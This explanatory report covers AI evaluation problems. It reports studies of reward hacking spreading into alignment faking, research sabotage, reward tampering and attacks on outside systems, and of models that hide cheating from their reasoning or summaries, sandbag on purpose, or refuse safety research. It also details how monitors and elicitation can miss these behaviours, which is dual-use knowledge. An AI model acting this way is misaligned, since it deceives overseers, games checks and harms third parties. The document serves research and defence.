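METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of what the model can do, and that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model.

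No scoring rule solves the problem. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 30. Counting the cheated tasks as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which assumes that the model could not have done any of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which assumes that it could have done them all. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, which assumes that they were about as hard as the rest. That is unlikely if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck.

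Time horizons can magnify the uncertainty. If a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in scoring can greatly change the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A customer deciding whether to give the model a week-long project needs to know which figure is most accurate. So does a safety team estimating how much damage the model could do, and for that team an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

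### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on artificial documents that described them or by describing them in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating, and tested it at intervals for other kinds of misbehaviour.

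The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its misalignment scores began to rise on all the tests at around the point when it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts. Without being trained to, it cooperated with hackers, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage a safety research project in 12% of the cases where it was given work on the project's code.

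Ordinary safety training reduced the model's misalignment but did not eliminate it. After training with human feedback on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in similar tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting took a one-line change to the prompt and reduced the final misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

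That result suggests that the effect of training on an act depends on what the act means in context, as well as on the act itself. When a model cheats against its instructions, the reward also strengthens whatever broader tendencies go with breaking rules. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is not disobedient, so the reward strengthens those tendencies less. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes the technique as placing a misaligned action in a context that makes it benign.

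Preventing the cheating serves both goals, because users get real solutions and the model doesn't learn the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation mainly protects against that wider misbehaviour, and a model that still cheats delivers bad work. In some settings, inoculation may also reduce the cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained models on prompts that explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, and the models showed less of it once the prompts stopped asking. The models still learned most of the useful skills. They present the method as a way of coping with imperfect feedback where better feedback is too expensive or unavailable. Greenblatt is less optimistic about its effect in practice, since he still sees overselling in models from companies that know about such techniques.

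One objection to the 2025 experiment is that the researchers had to teach the model how to cheat. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) started with a much more capable model, in Anthropic's Opus class, and trained it on 80 production environments known to be open to cheating. They consider the resulting model a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run might produce if a developer did little to prevent reward hacking.

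In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when doing so would satisfy a grader. Its chain of thought showed a strong desire for a high score. In tests with no clear grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of research sabotage, self-preservation or any interest in reward beyond the current task.

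The pattern is narrower than in the 2025 experiment, where misbehaviour spread to situations with no obvious connection to a score. The two experiments used different starting models and different training, and they don't show which pattern is more typical. A model that pursues only its current score has less reason than a schemer to seek lasting power. But it could still cause a catastrophe if a harmful act earned a high enough score, and ordinary alignment tests would give little warning.

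Qi and colleagues also asked whether reward hacking could explain several real security incidents in 2026. Their model never attacked outside systems without permission before the cheating-prone training, but did so in every simulated replication afterward. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor. METR investigated the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents responsible seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

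Newer models still have this tendency. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the older model had, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. That reason for caution is weaker for Qi and colleagues' model, which attacked third-party systems even after describing them as real.

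### Training models to admit faults

If developers can't prevent all cheating, they can at least try to get the model to report it. But a model that writes "I skipped the third test" may score lower than one that leaves the sentence out.

In 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed rewarding honesty separately from the answer. The model first answers the user's request, then writes a second output, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore still get full marks for admitting it. The researchers found that when their model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often confessed honestly, and that training modestly improved its confessions.

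The method fits Greenblatt's observation that models usually admit to unfinished work when he asks. It would in effect ask them automatically after every task. A user could then send back incomplete work, and a safety team could search thousands of confessions for patterns that no individual user would notice.

A confession doesn't improve the original answer, however. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't recognised, so confessions help less with research that is wrong for subtle reasons. Training them requires a judge that can tell honest confessions from false ones, at least often enough that the model does better by being honest. And a scheming model would have a strong reason to confess to minor faults while hiding the major one. Confessions are most promising against careless or habitual misreporting, which Greenblatt and the employee agree is common.

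### What readable reasoning reveals

A chain of thought can give a developer information that may be missing from both the answer and a confession. Suppose an agent returns a program that fails on large files. Its reasoning might show that it misread the request, didn't know how to solve the problem, or noticed the fault and decided to finish anyway. A clearer prompt might fix the misreading, but if the agent ignored a known fault, that is a reason to look at what training has rewarded.

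The same reasoning text can expose harmful behaviour. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often omitted or played down its cheating in summaries for users, while describing it as cheating in its chain of thought. Evaluators also use the reasoning to judge how far to trust their tests, since a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found that in 22.1% of samples GPT-5.5 wrote at least moderately clear statements that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

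Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI scores it by multiplying the share of cases with a property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the first group and clears 95% of the second scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero.

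In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. GPT-5.5 was about as monitorable overall as other reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, but less so on two sets of health questions. Questions in one set included a patient's guess at the diagnosis. GPT-5.5's chain of thought expressed caution about the guess and didn't cite it as evidence, yet across many runs the model was more likely to choose that diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. OpenAI concluded that the written reasoning had become less faithful to what influenced the answer. Such reasoning would mislead a doctor who relied on it as well as a monitor.

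Monitors also do better when they are told what to look for, as Greenblatt found with his reviewers. OpenAI tested its monitoring system by removing one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases at the second severity level or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at the third, the level human reviewers concentrate on. OpenAI is adding stages to find unfamiliar cases among those with lower ratings.

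Monitorability generally improves as the chain of thought gets longer, but longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who designed the tests in 2025, found that a developer could sometimes match a larger model's ability by letting a smaller one reason for longer. The smaller model's reasoning was more monitorable, but the model cost more to run. The extra time and expense are a moderate drawback where users can wait for an answer, but much harder to accept in a product that has to respond at once.

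### Why training on the reasoning can spoil it

If a developer penalises a model for writing plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it.

In a hypothetical coding task, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and passing earns a reward of 1. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating.

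| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first the penalty works, because an honest attempt earns more reward than open cheating. But once the model happens to cheat without mentioning it, training strongly favours that behaviour. Without the penalty, leaving the cheating out of its reasoning would earn the model no extra reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025 experiments. When they put strong pressure on the chain of thought, their model kept cheating at a significant rate, but its reasoning stopped revealing the intent.

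The developer then still gets bad work and has a harder time finding out why. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though this means giving up a signal that could improve behaviour in the short run. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it does not train on the chain of thought. Confessions avoid part of the problem because the developer penalises dishonesty in a separate report and can leave the reasoning alone.

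Monitorability could also fail if models learned to shape their reasoning deliberately. OpenAI tests for this by giving models more than 13,000 tasks with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 0.2% of chains that were 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI considers the low score good news because a model that can't control its reasoning on request will probably struggle to disguise it. But the test is indirect, since avoiding a word for 50,000 characters is a different skill from leaving out one revealing sentence. The health questions also show that reasoning can omit an important influence without any sign of deliberate control.

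In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, and that the graders it uses in training do not see the chain of thought. If both statements are right, hiding the reasoning from graders removes one known cause of decline but isn't enough to keep the reasoning readable. Given OpenAI's earlier results, shorter reasoning may explain the decline, and a developer could test this by comparing chains of equal length. If length is the cause, the developer can recover some monitorability by letting the model reason for longer, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Longer reasoning may not help if the reasoning has become less faithful at every length.

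## Drawing out full ability to measure danger

Developers also need a model's best work when they test how much harm it could do. Before a release, for example, they may test whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model performed at or near its best. To estimate the most harm a model could do, developers need the same methods that make it more useful.

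The gap between a model's test score and its full ability can be large. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave it a test that requires long written answers about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. With its normal safety training, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it outscored the experts.

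Testers can easily see when a model refuses a task, but they could miss it giving worse answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that some models did this to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to. As of January 2026, it had no evidence that they try to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Another AISI project, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early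 version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do such research, which would also lower their scores.

### From a test score to a limit on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a test of this kind into four steps. The developer first specifies a risk metric, such as how much the model raises a beginner's chance of producing a known pathogen. Nobody can safely measure that directly, so the developer builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work or covers easier parts of it, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. Testers then elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the result to a limit on the risk metric.

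Even with perfect elicitation, a test can mismeasure danger if it is a poor proxy. A model might find every mistake in a written procedure but be little help to a beginner who has never handled the equipment, so the test would overstate the danger. The model might also help in ways the test doesn't cover, and the danger would then be understated.

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation because they need different evidence. One is to match what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. The results of a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, are a reasonable limit on this if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. People can judge such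 comparisons of labour and skill fairly well.

The other purpose is to match what the model itself might do in deployment, where it could meet situations that bring out behaviour the tests did not. Testers therefore need a stand-in at least as dangerous as the real model could turn out to be. It is much harder to tell whether they have succeeded, because if the model is sandbagging, its test results don't show the full ability they would need to compare the stand-in with.

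Either limit applies only to the conditions of the test. If someone publishes a better way to retrain models or combine them with tools, an earlier red team no longer represents what attackers can do. Redwood Research suggests forecasting such advances and repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers.

### Prompting a model or training it on the task

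To match what a model might do in deployment, a developer can prompt a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the dangerous task.

Prompting is more convenient, since one helpful-only model can be used for many tests. Justifying it starts with listing the reasons the model might underperform. An aversion to harm will probably appear whenever a task looks dangerous, so including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training should remove it. A tendency to imitate people could also limit the model's performance on tasks that no person does, such as fooling a detector that reads its internal state. Sandbagging is harder to remove this way, because a model might underperform only on the few tests most important to its goals, and general training may not cover those.

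The developer must therefore argue separately that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research proposes three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out that sandbagging would serve it, its scores are in line with those of earlier models, and its performance drops as tasks get harder in the usual way. Ordinary training is also likely to remove sandbagging that affects many tasks, and sandbagging on only a few may leave an odd-looking gap in the model's abilities. This is less reassuring for abilities that nobody knows how to predict.

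According to the Redwood post, models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough. That judgment is less reliable now, because *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation.

A developer can use fine-tuning to try to remove sandbagging rather than rule it out. The developer trains the model on one set of tasks and measures its ability on another. This works only if a model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, and if the training then removes the behaviour. There is some reason to expect the training to do so, because holding back earns a worse score and stopping is a simple change that should take few examples, as removing refusals does.

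### How fine-tuning can miss an ability

Dangerous tasks are expensive to build, so a developer may have very few. Redwood Research imagines ten, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set. Training then never includes it, and the model's low score looks like inability. If the model sandbags on two tasks, the chance that both land in the test set drops to 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. A small training set is therefore most likely to miss sandbagging when the model does it on very few tasks.

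Developers may also choose training tasks that differ from the test tasks, so that training reveals an ability the model already has instead of teaching it a new one. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever it saw a certain date if someone trained it to do exactly that, but developers would learn little from this about what it could do before. However, the more the training and test tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to do its best on the training tasks and hold back on the test tasks.

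Training also relies on graders who can recognise the model's best work, which they may struggle to do when tasks are hard to check. Redwood Research thinks this may become a serious problem only when models far exceed human ability, since a person can spend a week assessing what a model did in five minutes.

Worked examples written by people have a similar limit, because people may not know the best approach for a model. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models check their scores about eight times as often as human participants. Training a model to copy human methods could make it perform worse.

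Finally, training may not stop a model from sandbagging on a tiny share of a large training set, because the model loses very little reward by doing so. If the dangerous ability lies in that share, the evaluation could miss it.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Researchers test elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether a method recovers it. They can't easily test a method on a model that is really sandbagging, because they would have to know its true ability already.

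In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without using the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples from a weaker model raised the locked model above the weaker model's level, but often left it far below its own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues considered this a problem for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

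They also tried reinforcement learning with no examples, using only a score for right and wrong answers. This often worked, but it depended on how well the locked model performed at the start. On hard mathematics problems, the model rarely produced a right answer, so there was little to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models in 2025 and, by Jang and colleagues' account, found that fine-tuning generally worked best.

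*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The first, from AISI and two partner organisations, prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless they received a password. The other three did their best, although two of them had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to find the underperformers. It had 160 person-hours to do so without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed.

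| Model | Was it underperforming? | Testers' confidence that it was, before they could train it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the testers had to be at least 90% confident that an underperformer was underperforming, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was. That rule probably pushed their figures towards the extremes. They got one model right in the first stage and two in the second. At the end of the first stage, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They found Yew suspicious even though it was a copy of the small, harmless model they were using for comparison, padded to look bigger.

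Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct worked example of a test task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. Prompting was unreliable, and training the models not to refuse did not raise their scores. Training on a different task often helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak. The Oak result fits the worry about training on tasks that differ from the test tasks.

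Training on one example also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so a jump in score did not prove sandbagging. Oak's score rose by about 35 points on the relevant test, although the password raised it by only 13. The training had apparently improved the model as well as unlocking its hidden ability. When the aim is to limit risk, overestimating a model's ability errs towards caution. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train on the test task to remove any possible sandbagging, without first having to prove that it exists. But this requires someone who can write a correct example, which may be impossible for open-ended research.

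*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes a way to recover hidden abilities in small open-weight models without retraining, by altering a model's internal state while it runs. For three ways of hiding an ability, the method worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the hidden performance. It failed completely on a fourth, which needed a different method. The researchers found the right alteration by comparing a model's internal state when it performed honestly with its state when it underperformed, but testers who suspect a real model of hiding an ability may have no honest examples to compare.

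One kind of training can recover a hidden ability when another fails. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered their abilities. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes a 2026 study in which even weak supervision could counter sandbagging, as long as the model couldn't tell training from deployment. The study used short, single-step tasks, whereas a long project would give a model many more chances to do subtly bad work.

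In all these experiments, researchers created the underperformance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from sandbagging that emerges from a model's own learned goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. But genuine sandbagging could be easier to detect if the model has to reason in its chain of thought about when to underperform.

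Greenblatt and colleagues tested a deeper kind of lock by training small models to hide abilities from the start instead of adding the lock later. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data. Redwood Research argues that if fine-tuning works against several different kinds of lock, this is fairly strong evidence that it would also work against natural sandbagging. The experiments support this where good examples exist, but they give much less support to prompting or to fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model.

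### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model has to consider what other people could turn it into. Before gpt-oss was released in 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Unlike most attackers, they could use OpenAI's own training system.

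They compared the result with existing open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it meaningfully helps beginners create known biological threats.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model still did worse than o3 on difficult security puzzles, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

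Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the High level.

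The researchers list several reasons why they may have missed some of the model's ability. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they compared their retrained model with rivals they had not retrained, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those rivals than it was. They may therefore have overestimated the added risk even if they underestimated the model's full ability.

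They also warn against looking only at added risk. If each new open-weight model is slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter.

### When better testing creates danger

Good elicitation leaves the developer with a more dangerous model, one that doesn't refuse and may have had extra training in a hazardous subject. Somebody could steal it, or it could do harm during the test. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that during routine AISI tests, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The intrusion into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier also began in an internal cybersecurity test. Developers therefore need more secure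 test environments as they get better at eliciting dangerous abilities.

A detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could also help an attacker do the same. Keeping that account secret solves only part of the problem, because many such abilities have ordinary uses. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone could increase a model's ability to do harm as a by-product of training it for general science or defensive security work.

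One reply is to restrict access to the test models and to the details of how testers made them. OpenAI did not release its retrained versions of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of their methods, and judged that the value of being open about the process outweighed what an attacker could learn from it. But with these restrictions, outsiders can't easily repeat the work or check whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.

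A developer can also accept imperfect elicitation and leave a safety margin. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 20 on a test before elicitation and 44 after it, and the developer considers a score of 55 or more dangerous. If the method recovers 80% of the hidden ability, the model's true level is 20 + 24/0.8, or 50, which is below the threshold. If it recovers only 60%, the true level is 20 + 24/0.6, or 60, which is above it. Experiments with locked models can help the developer choose a recovery rate to assume, but they can't establish the rate for a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

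A wide margin lets testers stop before they have built the most dangerous version they could. However, developers restrict access to a model when its estimated ability is too high, so a wide margin will make some harmless models less useful by putting them above the limit. An open-weight model needs an even wider margin. The developer can't withdraw it if a later test goes badly, so the margin must also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

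## Refusals, classifiers and access by user

A developer may release a model that tests show could help someone do serious harm, provided the developer can keep that help from the wrong people. It can train the model to refuse, use a separate system to block requests or answers, or reserve the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted. These methods all reduce misuse, but they also hinder some legitimate work. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model or its safeguards turn away a harmless request.

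### Teaching a model to help and to refuse

Developers use the same reinforcement learning to teach refusal and helpfulness. They include harmful requests in the training, and human raters or an AI grader score refusals higher than answers to these requests. Nobody can give the model a complete list of what to refuse, so it has to generalise from examples, and it may learn the wrong cue. If most training requests that mention poison deserve a refusal, the model may also refuse a parent who asks which houseplants are poisonous.

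Refusal training changes what a model will write but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who can retrain the model can remove its refusals, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. Filtering the training data limits what the model learns.

Raters who give each answer a single score have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm, and they will differ. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgments. Their crowdworkers compared pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

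The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to predict the harm judgments. They used both to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human evaluators found that it became more helpful and less harmful.

### A limit on average harm

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the training problem in this form:

maximise E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] subject to E[*C*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ *d*

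Here *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer, *R* is the reward for helpfulness and *C* is the cost of harm. E means the average over requests and answers, and *d* is the highest average cost the developer will accept. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, combines the goal and the limit in one expression:

*L*(θ, λ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) − λ(*C*(*x*, *y*) − *d*)]

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and λ, which is never negative, sets how heavily harm is penalised. Training alternates between adjusting θ to increase *L* and adjusting λ, which is raised if the average cost is above *d* and lowered if it is below. Because λ changes with the model's behaviour, nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

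Suppose a full answer to a borderline chemistry question earns a reward of 5 at a cost of 2, while a refusal earns 1 at no cost. When λ is 1, the full answer is worth 3 and the refusal 1, so training favours answering. When λ is 3, the full answer is worth −1, so training favours refusing. The preference switches at λ = 2. If the cost model wrongly assigns a cost of 2 to answering a harmless question with the same rewards, the model will start refusing that question at λ = 2 too. A developer can reduce over-refusal by accepting more harm, which lowers λ, or by improving the cost model, which need not reduce safety.

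A limit on the average cost still allows a single answer to be very harmful. Suppose the limit *d* is 0.01 and the model gives a million answers, of which 999,999 have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 5,000. The average cost is 0.005, which is within the limit. Dai and colleagues started with a condition on every answer, but replaced it with one on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Their cost model also gives harmless answers negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. Nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

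The cost also doesn't measure how much damage an answer could do. The cost model learns from people's judgments about which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is safe, but not about how many people each could hurt. Instructions that could lead to mass death might score only somewhat worse than advice on committing an ordinary crime.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and proposes a method that provides one with high probability. But the limit applies to the average cost, so even certainty that a model meets it would tell a developer little about the model's worst answer. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward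 Augmentation* (2026). This is better suited to preventing catastrophic harm, though training can still account for rare answers only if some of them appear in the sample.

### What refusals cost

The best-known early measurement is from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models with human feedback and found that the models did worse on some public language tests. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned training with human feedback in general, on models far weaker than today's, and doesn't show how much refusals reduce the usefulness of current models.

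Over-refusal benchmarks more directly measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. A low rate of harmful answers may therefore mean only that a model refuses readily, so developers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless prompts to tell whether it has become better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

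Refusal training can also weaken answers to requests unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason at length. The models gave fewer harmful answers, but their accuracy on reasoning tests fell. Training on short, immediate refusals made them safer than training on examples that reasoned before answering, but it also reduced their accuracy more. The loss may depend on the order of training, so a developer that teaches reasoning and refusal together might lose less accuracy.

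In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, which works badly for questions that a safety engineer or an arsonist might ask. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead, so the model can explain the general principle and leave out the details that would help an arsonist.

As a simplified example, suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. A complete answer with dangerous details gets 1.0 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a useful general explanation gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours the explanation. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5 was safer on such ambiguous requests than its refusal-trained o3 model, its mistakes were less severe, and it was more helpful. The method also needs a grader that can identify dangerous details, and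 in specialised science its judgments can be hard to check.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate AI system that reads the conversation and blocks a response if it detects something dangerous. Because it is separate, a developer can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the main model, and it doesn't weaken the answers it lets through. However, it requires more computation and makes mistakes.

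Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

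A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. That is about 5,000 refusals per 10 million requests, compared with roughly 38,000 at the earlier rate. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. It was more accurate than the older system but used about 50% more compute. They then reduced its compute use by a factor of 40. Given the older system's overhead of 23.7%, the final overhead would be about 0.9% (23.7 × 1.5 / 40), though this is a rough estimate because the underlying models changed between the two studies.

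Most of the reduction in compute came from checking in two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because an alarm there leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model already produces, so it adds almost no compute.

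Cunningham and colleagues also had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Better safeguards can therefore have fewer drawbacks than worse ones, at least for weapons of mass destruction, the narrow subject these classifiers cover.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

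| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Blocking may still be worthwhile. At the 0.1% rate, the developer blocks about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. That is reasonable if the harmful request could have contributed to an epidemic, but not if it was for a rude poem. Even when blocking is justified, the developer shouldn't close an account or call the police because of one flag, since the user is almost certainly innocent.

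A second, independent check reduces false alarms. If it clears 99% of them and confirms 95% of the true alarms, about 100 false and 90 true alarms remain, so nearly half the flags are correct. But the system now misses 10 harmful requests instead of 5.

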